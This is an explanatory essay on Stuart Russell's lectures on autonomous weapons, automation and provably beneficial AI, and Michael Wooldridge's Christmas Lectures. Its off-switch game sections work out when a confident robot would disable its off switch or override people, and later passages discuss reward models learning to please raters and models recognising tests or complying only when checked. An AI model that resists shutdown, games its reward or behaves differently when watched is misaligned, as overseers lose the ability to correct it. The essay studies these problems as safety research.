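American and British delegations in Geneva have argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to civilians because machines could identify targets faster and more accurately than people. Russell considers this perhaps the most serious argument against his position. He doubts that such identification was technically possible in 2015 but accepts that the technology has improved since.

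Russell replies that the argument assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones now. He expects autonomous weapons to have different owners and targets, and to be used in less clear-cut settings. He calls the assumption that only one's own side will have them the "sole ownership fallacy". The number of civilians killed depends on the number of attacks as well as the deaths per attack. If a more accurate weapon halved the deaths per attack but armies and militias attacked three times as often, total deaths would rise by half. Russell told the Lords that piloted drones in Ukraine had made attacks more accurate and had probably raised casualties among soldiers, because trenches no longer hid them.

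Russell's reply shows that accuracy alone would not protect civilians, but whether autonomous weapons would kill more of them depends on how much more often people would attack, which he does not estimate. His point about testing is stronger. The laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate as well as aimed at a legitimate target. Engineers can test whether a program can tell a tank from a bus, but whether an attack is proportionate depends on the whole military situation, and Russell finds it hard to see how a laboratory could reproduce that.

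Russell came to think the early campaign had made a strategic mistake by emphasising accidents, such as a robot mistaking a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Better software weakens that objection but strengthens the one about mass killing, because a swarm that recognises people reliably is better at killing the ones its owner has chosen.

### The treaty Russell wanted

Russell wanted a legally binding ban and was optimistic in the lecture about getting one, citing the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and blinding lasers. The landmine treaty is a mixed precedent because the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

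Inspectors would have to tell a factory making autonomous drones from one making piloted drones, though the two may look identical. Russell suggested to the Lords that a treaty could require every piloted weapon to have a physical gap between its onboard computer and its firing circuit, so that a software update could not make it autonomous. Inspectors could also compare the number of drones with the number of piloting stations. The aim was to prevent mass production. Russell thought a small workshop could still convert civilian drones, but would gain little by making them autonomous because it could simply use pilots.

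In late 2019 Russell and a group that included supporters of autonomous weapons discussed a compromise. States would ban small autonomous weapons for killing people but keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The proposal resembled the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Russell thought it better than nothing. It would rule out swarms, but it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

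In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a response to Russell's essay, Trager suggests trying to stop the weapons from spreading (non-proliferation), because the major powers do not agree to give up militarily important technology. The major powers have so far behaved as Trager describes. UN talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that some 100 states wanted binding rules by November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

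The delegates settled for much less. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from a treaty campaigner's point of view. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. The states set themselves a deadline of 2028. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

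In his essay, Russell predicted that the diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a vote. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a large majority there. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons programmes are the most likely to stay out.

### Use in war by late 2026

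Reports differ on how widely armies already use autonomous weapons, partly because they use terms differently. Deen describes growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. A Reuters report in The Straits Times refers more cautiously to "AI-assisted" weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A drone whose software keeps it on a target chosen by a soldier is AI-assisted, but it is not autonomous by Russell's definition. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some cases but have not been widely rolled out.

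Even the best-known case is disputed. A 2021 UN report described Kargu drones as having "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and Russell treats this as autonomous killing. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements, in which the manufacturer promised autonomous hits on human targets. The advertisements are good evidence of what the manufacturer claimed to sell, but not of who or what chose the targets in Libya.

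Russell was right that the weapons were feasible, but armies have adopted them more slowly than the roboticists' estimate of 18 months might suggest. He told the Lords that the delay surprised most AI researchers. He attributed it partly to officials' fear of breaking the laws of war and partly to the most talented researchers refusing to work on such weapons. Both are reasons to think restraint is possible without a treaty, at least for a while and in some countries.

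### Automation and the paintbrush

Russell's third lecture was about jobs. He took the term "technological unemployment" from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who used it in 1930 for the unemployment that results when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Many later economists dismissed the idea as a Luddite fantasy. Russell disagreed, and explained why with an analogy about paintbrushes that he also uses in *Human Compatible*.

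If paintbrushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take so long that nobody could afford it, and there would be no house painters. As brushes get wider, the price falls, more people have their houses painted, and painters find work. Eventually one person with a team of robots, equivalent to a brush a hundred metres wide, can paint a house in an hour, and a few such people can paint every house that anyone wants painted. If a house takes *t* hours and people want *D* houses painted at the resulting price, the total work is *D* × *t* hours. When *t* halves, employment rises only if *D* more than doubles. Demand can keep growing that fast for a long time, but not once most houses have fresh paint. So machines having created jobs in an industry up to now is weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

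Most economists would reply that painters are only one part of the economy. Householders who spend less on painting can spend more on other things, which other people have to provide. Russell described this "wealth effect" in the lecture and does not deny it, but he objects that displaced workers can move only to jobs that machines have not also taken. On a World Economic Forum podcast recorded around the time of the broadcasts, he asked listeners to imagine that everyone on Earth had a twin who was more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing, and he thought nobody would keep their job in that case.

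The twins, however, cost nothing, and there is one for every worker. Real machines need chips and electricity, and while these are scarce, it pays to use machines where their advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people, even tasks the machines would do better. Economists call this comparative advantage. It means some work would remain, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. The economists' reply is therefore strongest while machines are expensive or can do only some jobs, and much weaker against Russell's argument, which is about cheap general-purpose AI.

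Even when new jobs appear, the people who lost the old ones may be unable to do them. On the podcast Russell doubted that someone who had driven a truck for 25 years could easily retrain to care for the elderly. The workers he described as at risk were mostly manual workers, such as the three or four million people who pick goods from warehouse shelves and some 25 million taxi drivers. He expected machines that understand language to affect perhaps 500 million jobs, but only after machines that can see had affected as many. But in 2023 he told the Lords that large language models could do far more than he would have expected five years earlier, so office workers may be affected sooner than he supposed.

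### Work between people

Russell thought people would keep an advantage in work centred on dealing with other people, such as caring, teaching and coaching. He said on the podcast that you don't need a doctorate in neuroscience to know what it is like to hit your thumb with a hammer or lose a parent. People share such experiences, while a machine has to work out what they are like. He expected more people to move into these jobs as machines took over the rest.

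Many of the jobs pay badly. Russell argued that an orthopaedic surgeon earns $5,000 an hour and a babysitter $5 because the surgeon knows how to mend a leg, while nobody really knows how to bring up a child well. He wanted a new science of how to improve other people's lives, and an education system to go with it, and warned that both would take a long time to build. But babysitters also earn little because a great many people can do the work. If millions of displaced workers joined them, pay could fall even if everybody became better at the job.

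The claim also depends on people wanting a human who knows what pain is like rather than a machine that talks as if it does. In 2023 Russell told the Lords that nobody had expected that a large language model could convince someone it was conscious. If machines can do that, human workers may benefit less than he hoped from having the same kind of nervous system as their customers.

Keynes supports only part of this picture. He called technological unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and looked forward to a time when people's real problem would be how to use their leisure well. In a lecture at Gresham College, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) points out that Keynes says little about why people might fail to find new uses for labour. Russell tries to explain why with his examples of the brushes and the twins. The programme description on Global Player includes the question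 of whether Keynes was right that we were born to "strive", but Keynes wrote that we have been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". His wording suits Russell's argument better, because people can change how they train their children.

Russell expected general-purpose AI to reduce employment in virtually all sectors and to widen inequality. "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution," he told the Edinburgh audience, according to the World Socialist Movement. He did not say how a government would persuade the owners of the machines to pay for redistribution.

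On the podcast he also described how the end of work could lead people to lose control even if no machine resisted them. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people let a machine run their civilisation and then stop learning how it works. Until now every generation has had to teach the next, because running a power station or a hospital takes people with training that books alone can't provide. Russell estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning in total, and he worries that people who no longer need the knowledge will stop passing it on.

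## Russell's fourth lecture: machines that are unsure what people want

In his first lecture, Russell traced the control problem to machines that pursue fixed objectives. In his fourth, "AI: A Future for Humans", he proposed instead building machines that try to give people what they want while remaining unsure what that is.

Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the definition of intelligence behind the standard model suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but not machines, which should pursue ours. Since our objectives are in our heads, no machine can have a complete copy of them.

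Fitton (2022), a retired GP who posted passages from the lectures as *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Russell as saying that AI systems must "know they don't know the true objective" and that this would solve the control problem. Fitton's notes contain slips, such as dating a 1951 remark of Turing's to 1936, so the quotation may not be exact. The mathematics behind the proposal supports a more limited claim, that such a machine has a reason to accept correction as long as certain conditions hold.

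### The three principles

The European Union had asked Russell whether Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which come from science fiction, could become actual law. He replied that they were illogical and unworkable, according to the World Socialist Movement. He offered three principles of his own instead:

1. A machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
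3. What people do is its ultimate source of information about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean more than tastes. In his 2022 essay, he defines them as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", meaning how a person would rank the ways the whole future might go, allowing for the chance of each. Under the first principle, the machine has no interests of its own, unlike an employee, who has to be paid to care about the firm's goals. It would protect itself from damage only because a working machine is useful to somebody.

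Russell compared the second principle with menus, market research and democracy. Restaurants have menus because cooks don't know what each customer wants, and companies survey buyers and governments hold elections for much the same reason. The comparison makes the idea sound less strange, but restaurants and governments also have their own interests, and customers and voters can usually get rid of them. Russell's proposal depends on whether people could still get rid of a very capable machine.

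Uncertainty alone would not change how a machine behaves. Suppose it gives probability P(θ) to each possible set of preferences θ, and an action *a* would be worth U(*a*, θ) to a person with those preferences. It can then work out the average

Σ P(θ) × U(*a*, θ)

and maximise that as if it were a fixed objective. A restaurant that could not take orders would be in this position, and would cook everyone the dish that customers like best on average. Russell points out that the shortcut fails once the machine can get more evidence about what people want. It then has a reason to ask, to watch, and to wait for an answer before doing anything drastic. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions, but they went on assuming a perfectly known objective. Russell finds this hard to explain. A program that recommends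 medical treatment, for example, cannot know in advance how the patient, the family and the taxpayer weigh a longer life against pain or cost.

In the third principle, Russell counts many things as behaviour, including commands, requests, permissions, inaction, the objects people make and the institutions they set up. The World Socialist Movement reports that in the lecture he also included written records, and warned against relying only on what some people say, because they may be mistaken or malicious.

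### The assistance game

Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical set-up called an assistance game. In the simplest version, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, which is how much the person values the outcome. Only the person knows what she values. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises these probabilities as it sees what she does.

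The original name was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour, and the inverse problem is to infer the rewards from the behaviour. The word "cooperative" matters because a person who knows that a robot is learning from her will act differently. If she is showing it how to make coffee, for example, she might hold up the tin and point to the label, which she wouldn't do if she were alone. The robot should treat this as teaching, not as evidence that she values holding up tins.

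Russell cites several results about robots that play this game well. Under certain assumptions about its starting probabilities, such a robot will not, on average, leave the person worse off. It will tend to avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it will favour actions that give her more options. In the first lecture's example of the acid oceans, such a machine would have a reason to check before it used up the oxygen. It would still have to learn which changes people would welcome, because they do want the acidity changed and a machine that changed nothing would be useless.

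### The off-switch game

The best-known result concerns whether a machine would let somebody switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) studies this with a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action and moves first. It can act at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off.

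Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. (These figures are only for illustration.) Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average. The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, which is the value of the information in her decision. If she switches it off, the action would have been bad for her, and since the robot's only objective is to satisfy her preferences, it loses nothing by stopping.

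A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting, because acting gives it 10 and waiting gives it at most 10. If there is any chance she will stop it by mistake, waiting is worse and the robot has a reason to disable the switch, which illustrates the problem with the standard model.

People make mistakes, however. If she errs with probability *e* in either direction, she wrongly stops a good action or wrongly allows a bad one, and waiting is worth

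0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is better than acting at once only when *e* is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The person's decision to press the switch must also depend on whether the robot's action is good. If lightning pressed the switch at random, the press would provide no information, and the robot would have no reason to leave the switch connected.

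An error rate that stays the same however much is at stake is a simplification. In the paper, the person is more likely to err when little is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how unreliable she is. When β is close to zero she almost always chooses correctly, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

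Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] is how strongly, on average, her willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and her reliability. The second is the expected loss from overruling if her decision to overrule were unrelated to the action's value. So the robot waits when it is unsure and she is competent, but not when it is confident and she is error-prone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and this model of error, on the grounds that neither is usually realistic, and shows that the robot's choice in the general case depends on only five statistics.

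Engineers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who exaggerates the robot's uncertainty. The robot became more willing to wait but less useful to its owner, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. This is a problem for general-purpose AI, which would have a great many possible actions.

The lecture gave Radio 4 listeners the conclusion without the algebra. In the World Socialist Movement's summary, a machine must always let people switch it off, in case the machine is the problem. That is a stronger claim than the game supports, because the robot in the game allows this only when the person is a good enough judge, as the toddler example shows.

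### When the machine has learned enough

A machine that learns what people want will become less uncertain, and its reason for deferring will shrink. Critics of the scheme, including the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch example shows how quickly it could happen. Keep the payoffs at +10 and −20, and let the robot grow more confident that the action is good:

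| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot prefers to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is 99 per cent sure will bypass anyone who makes the wrong decision more than about one time in fifty, and few people are that reliable about complicated plans.

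Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants, and decide for itself. With the original figures, a robot that could find out for itself whether the action was good would get 8, the same as if it waited for a person who never makes mistakes and more than if it waited for one who sometimes does.

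Defenders of the scheme can reply that a machine which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs correcting. If it is 99 per cent sure, and that confidence is accurate, people do better on average when it overrides them. This reply is sound if the confidence is justified, but a machine can only learn preferences that it considered possible at the start. In its *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, the blog Slate Star Codex retells Russell's example of a robot that gathers excellent evidence that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents each, when in fact she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never allowed for that possibility, no amount of evidence will correct it, and it will become more and more confident of something false. Allowing for every possibility doesn't work either, because the robot would then learn only what paperclips were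 worth to her at one particular minute of one particular day.

Russell's results depend on assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities. Somebody has to choose those probabilities, and a bad choice can bring back the King Midas problem. A machine that gives no probability to people caring about oxygen has the same problem as one whose objective omits oxygen. Russell's scheme still improves on the standard model, because including a possibility is easier than stating exactly what people want, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of specifying what they want.

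Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly could need an off switch, because she may know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. But the robot may also know things that she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players who see only part of the situation. A perfectly rational person may then stop a good plan because she can't see why it is good, and the robot can't tell this from an error. The gap in knowledge would probably be widest with the most capable machines, which people would also most want to be able to stop.

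### Reading preferences from behaviour

Under the third principle, the machine uses people's behaviour as evidence of what they want, but people often act against their own preferences. In Russell's example, a chess player loses after making a move that allowed a forced defeat, and a machine that assumed she was rational would infer that she wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the machine needs an account of how people actually think, including how little they can work out in the time they have.

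Most actions also make sense only as part of a larger plan. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction, then chooses a sentence, and eventually presses a key, rather than comparing every possible sequence of words. An observer can learn almost nothing about what she values from a single keystroke without knowing which plan it belongs to. Russell concludes that a machine probably needs to understand a lot about how people organise their lives before it can interpret what they do.

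Russell treats these difficulties as research problems, and there is some reason for optimism, since people infer one another's wishes from imperfect behaviour all the time. But a losing move could come from a player who wanted to win and blundered or from one who wanted to lose and played well. Watching more games won't necessarily distinguish the two, because any behaviour can fit many combinations of preferences and mistakes. The machine needs assumptions about which mistakes people tend to make, and it can't get these from the behaviour it is trying to explain. In practice people also explain themselves, and a player who says she wanted to win is probably telling the truth, but the machine still needs some basis for believing her.

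### Whose preferences count

An assistance game with one person does not address what a machine should do when people disagree. Suppose an action is worth +10 to one person and −20 to her neighbour. If she holds the off switch, the robot goes ahead, and if the neighbour holds it, the robot stops. Adding the two numbers gives −10, but this assumes that a unit of benefit to one person equals a unit to the other, which economists and philosophers have disputed for generations. Russell also points to the difficulty that some people want others to suffer, and that some want to be richer than their neighbours, which a machine cannot arrange for everyone.

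He considers these open questions, and researchers have begun to study assistance games with several people. Conflict is not a reason to prefer the standard model, because whoever writes a fixed objective also decides whose interests count, usually without saying so. But it limits what Russell can promise, because a machine that deferred perfectly to its owner could still harm everyone else. A government or company might want such a machine for that reason.

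Preferences also change. In the essay Russell asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the same person in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine trying to satisfy preferences could also do better by gradually making them easier to satisfy, which is what he accused social media algorithms of doing. The three principles don't by themselves rule this out. If success means satisfying whatever a person wants at the end, a machine can succeed by teaching her to want very little. If only her present preferences count, it might prevent her from changing her mind. Russell considers the problem important and does not claim to have solved it.

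### Applying the scheme to learned networks

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had a more practical objection. An assistance game assumes that the machine has identifiable parts: a set of probabilities over human preferences, a rule for revising them, and a planner that uses them to choose actions. But a large neural network consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. Engineers can't find where it represents its uncertainty about what people want, let alone set that uncertainty to the right level.

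The scheme suits these networks far less well than it would suit the logic-based designs that Russell expected to return. Some critics argue that it would leave most of the problem unsolved for any kind of machine, because nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, which the game takes as given.

Defenders of Russell's approach answer that stating the right problem is worth doing before anyone has a full solution, and that engineers could train a network to play assistance games without building in the parts by hand. This is a reasonable argument for research. A network that learned to defer in simulated games might also defer elsewhere, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it, because the theorem applies to a machine that maximises the expected satisfaction of somebody's preferences, and nobody knows how to check that a trained network does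 this.

### What developers did instead

Russell hoped that AI researchers would come to see benefiting people as part of doing their job well, as doctors see healing. He also expected companies to have a financial motive to adopt safe designs. In the essay, he reasons that one serious failure could damage a whole industry, and notes that makers of mobile phone software already accept standards that a computer can check. He was less hopeful about enforcement. Someone who removed the safety features to take over the world could destroy it by accident, and governments' record against malicious software gave him little confidence that they could prevent this.

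The large developers did not adopt assistance games. To turn text predictors into useful assistants, they relied heavily on training from human feedback. In its common form, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

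1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. The formula has the same form as the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a person deciding whether to press the off switch. Both describe someone who usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value.

So developers adopted something close to Russell's third principle, since the system learns what people want from the choices they make. They did much less with the second. A reward model normally gives each answer a single score, and training pushes the language model to maximise it. *Book Review* quotes a passage from *Human Compatible* in which Russell writes that reward signals "provide information about the accumulation of actual reward", and that it is a mistake to treat the two as the same thing. A robot that works to make its owner say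 "thank you" could succeed by threatening her, but one that takes her thanks as evidence that it has helped would gain nothing from the threat, because forced thanks are not evidence. A system trained on human feedback is like the first robot, because it learns to maximise the score. If raters prefer wrong answers that sound right, it learns to give them. This is still the standard model, except that engineers learned the objective from people instead of writing it down.

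Current assistants ask what a user meant and often check before doing something irreversible, much as Russell's machine would. They probably do this because training rewarded it, and they may not be calculating what the user's answer would be worth. This difference from Russell's machine may matter only in unfamiliar situations, where a trained habit of asking may not carry over but an incentive to ask would still apply.

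Developers also train models on written principles. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI a specification for its own, and both companies use these documents in training alongside human ratings. Developers can use written principles to tell a model directly not to undermine human oversight, which Russell hoped would follow from the model's uncertainty about what people want. The advantage of such a rule over the assistance game is that it doesn't lapse as the model becomes more confident about what people want. But the model has to learn the rule in training, and it may learn to comply only when it expects somebody to check.

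Developers have trouble telling whether the training has worked. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without the company knowing. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, responded in October with their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect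 a higher risk if there were one.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A low risk that depends on limited abilities is reassuring only temporarily, because developers are working to remove those limits. The review does not show that Russell's design would have done better, since nobody has built a comparably capable system based on it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) finds the same difficulty across the industry. Companies publish alignment test results, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training made the models safer or merely taught them to pass the tests.

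## Wooldridge's Christmas Lectures: demonstrations and a sceptical account of risk

Russell wanted researchers to build a different kind of machine, while Wooldridge set out to explain the kind his young audience already used. In Lab News' *Looking under the hood of AI*, an interview about the lectures, he said that anyone who looks inside an AI system is "not dealing with a mind, or consciousness, but rather with a tool", much like a calculator, and that understanding this makes its rapid advance a lot less daunting. So he intended the demonstrations to reassure as well as to teach. They could only partly do this, because an engineer may know exactly how a neural network learns without knowing what it has learned, which is the main worry for people who study the control problem.

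Wooldridge had never done serious television before. According to a University of Oxford case study of his public work, which ChatGPT helped draft, he spent much of 2023 revising the scripts, and the Royal Institution's demonstration team devised many of the experiments. The team told him that tradition called for an explosion and a dog. He also had to rely on children he had never met, and could not be sure the demonstrations would work until the day of filming.

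### How to Build an Intelligent Machine

The first lecture opened with a humanoid robot, Ai-Da, painting Wooldridge's portrait. Ai-Da Robot's *Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* describes Ai-Da as the first "ultra-realistic" robot to take part in the series. It was an odd opening for a lecturer who said in BBC Science Focus' *Would you swear at ChatGPT if it had a head?* that AI "should never be presented as if it's a human being".

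In the imitation game, a judge types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to work out which is which from their answers alone. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 because he thought the question whether machines can think was too vague to be worth discussing. The children in the theatre played a version of the game to see whether AI could now pass. Wooldridge told BBC Science Focus beforehand that no program could realistically have passed until the previous couple of years, and that he did not know how the game would turn out.

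The game works well on a stage, but one round is weak evidence. Several hundred children reading the same answers amount to a single experiment, because one clumsy reply can sway them all. The game also rewards a machine for seeming human rather than for being capable. In Turing's own specimen conversation, for example, the machine takes about thirty seconds to answer an addition problem and gets it wrong. If Searle's Chinese room argument is right, a machine that passes may still understand nothing.

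Wooldridge then compared the way AI learns with the way the brain works, using living neurons. A neuron receives signals from many others. Some push it towards firing and some hold it back, and when the total passes a threshold it sends out a pulse of its own. An artificial neuron keeps only the arithmetic. It multiplies each input *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and fires if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … > threshold.

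*The Truth about AI* (Smith, 2024) describes an on-stage demonstration in which liquid filled containers until it activated a "neuron". The containers stood for a simple classifier, a network that sorts things into categories. One can picture each input as liquid flowing through a tap, and its weight as how far the tap is open.

Suppose a neuron should fire for apples but not for bananas. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, for redness and roundness, multiplies each by a weight, and fires if the total reaches 1. The weights start at 1 for redness and 0.5 for roundness. A green apple scores 0.2 for redness and 0.9 for roundness, so the total is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 and the neuron does not fire. A simple training rule then increases each weight by half of its input, giving weights of 1.1 and 0.95. The same apple now produces 0.22 + 0.855, or about 1.08, and the neuron fires. A banana scoring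 0.1 for redness and 0.2 for roundness produces only 0.3, so the neuron still does not fire for it. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which the example changed without anyone writing a rule about green apples.

Large networks have many layers, and an error in the output does not show which of the millions or billions of weights caused it. Engineers use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error to calculate how much a small change in each weight would reduce it. They then adjust all the weights slightly and repeat the process with the next example. The audience watched drones being trained to recognise structures in the lecture theatre and fly through them without a pilot, which requires the same sort of learning applied to camera images.

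The comparison with the brain is helpful up to this point but can mislead if taken further. Artificial neurons are numbers in a computer, and most networks learn in a separate period of training, whereas a living brain keeps changing as it works. The resemblance does not show that a large enough network will think as people do, though it might still solve the same problems in a different way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

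### Predicting the next word

The University of Oxford lists an explanation of large language models among the contents of the first lecture, and Wooldridge had planned to teach it through games. Such a model gives a score *s* to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(word) = exp(*s* of that word) / Σ exp(*s* of each possible word).

A program might have to continue the sentence "The audience gave the lecturer a round of". If it scores "applause" 5, "golf" 2 and "drinks" 1, and everything else too low to matter, the probabilities are about 94, 5 and 2 per cent. The program picks a word, adds it to the sentence and calculates again. In training, engineers hide the next word of real text and adjust the weights to give that word a higher probability. After many repetitions, the network can keep improving only by learning grammar, facts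 and styles of argument.

This explains a familiar fault of chatbots, which is that they make false statements. The probabilities reflect which words are likely to follow, and a plausible false statement may be more likely than an awkward true one. There is also no entry to look up and correct because, as Wooldridge told Lab News, the data is hidden in the network, with no obvious database where one could find "information about Mike".

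He also told the magazine that ChatGPT is "doing nothing more than predicting what you want to hear". This conflates two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict what text usually comes next, whether or not anyone wants to hear it. His description better fits the second stage, in which the model is trained on human feedback.

The lecture then turned to whether AI might one day help people understand animals. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 1/3* credits Tom Mustill, a biologist and film-maker who works with a project on translating whale calls. A network could learn to predict the next click in a whale's call without anyone knowing what the click means. People can check a chatbot's sentences against the world because they already speak its language, but researchers would have to connect whale sounds to what the animals were doing at the time.

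### My AI Life

The dog appeared in the second lecture. Her name was Freya, and she helped to explain how reinforcement learning uses rewards. Suppose a dog attaches a value *V* to sitting on command, starting from 0, and a treat has a reward *r* of 1. A simple rule moves the value part of the way towards each reward:

new *V* = *V* + α(*r* − *V*).

If α, the learning rate, is 0.5, the value rises to 0.5 after one treat, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The term *r* − *V* measures how much better the result was than expected, so learning slows as the treat becomes less surprising. The dog has to sit at least once before anyone can reward it for sitting, which is why learning programs spend some of their time trying moves that do not look best.

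Games suit this method because a computer can play them millions of times and the result is always clear. Teaching a computer Go is harder than teaching a dog to sit, because the reward comes only at the end, when a player may have made more than a hundred moves. AlphaGo learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position, so it could compare moves long before the game ended. It first copied expert players and then improved by playing against itself. The Royal Institution's *The Truth about AI 2/3* credits Demis Hassabis, who led AlphaGo's maker DeepMind, along with Sony's AI company and the makers of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Wooldridge had hoped to have children from the audience play with some of the most sophisticated game AI in the world.

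A racing program learns to do whatever earns it points. If it gains points for finishing quickly and loses none for collisions, it may learn to ram the other cars. Viewers who understood Freya's treats could therefore follow Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives, although the lecture presented rewards as a way to train a champion.

Much of the lecture concerned medicine. Wooldridge showed AI tools for planning cancer treatment and monitoring Parkinson's disease, and members of the team behind AlphaFold joined him on stage. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working one out in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold learned from structures already worked out in laboratories, and it also compares related proteins across species. If two amino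 acids far apart in the sequence tend to change together as species evolve, they probably touch when the protein folds. Wooldridge told Lab News that AlphaFold was the most striking example of AI in healthcare he had come across.

The artist Eric Drass then helped the audience make a collaborative picture. Many image generators learn from captioned pictures that engineers have gradually covered with random specks. The network learns to estimate what was added at each stage so that it can remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts with only specks and removes them step by step, using the user's words as a guide. Wooldridge asked whether the creator is the AI, the person who set it to work, or the artists whose pictures it learned from. This is hard to settle because the program normally builds the image afresh rather than pasting pieces together, but it could not do so without the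 artists' work.

### The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare?

Wooldridge began the last lecture with a ride in a driverless car and an explanation of how it perceives the road. The Royal Institution says the car gets better the more it drives. This is usually because its makers collect recordings of situations the software handled badly, retrain the network and send the new version to every car. Many AI researchers expect such cars to make the streets safer eventually.

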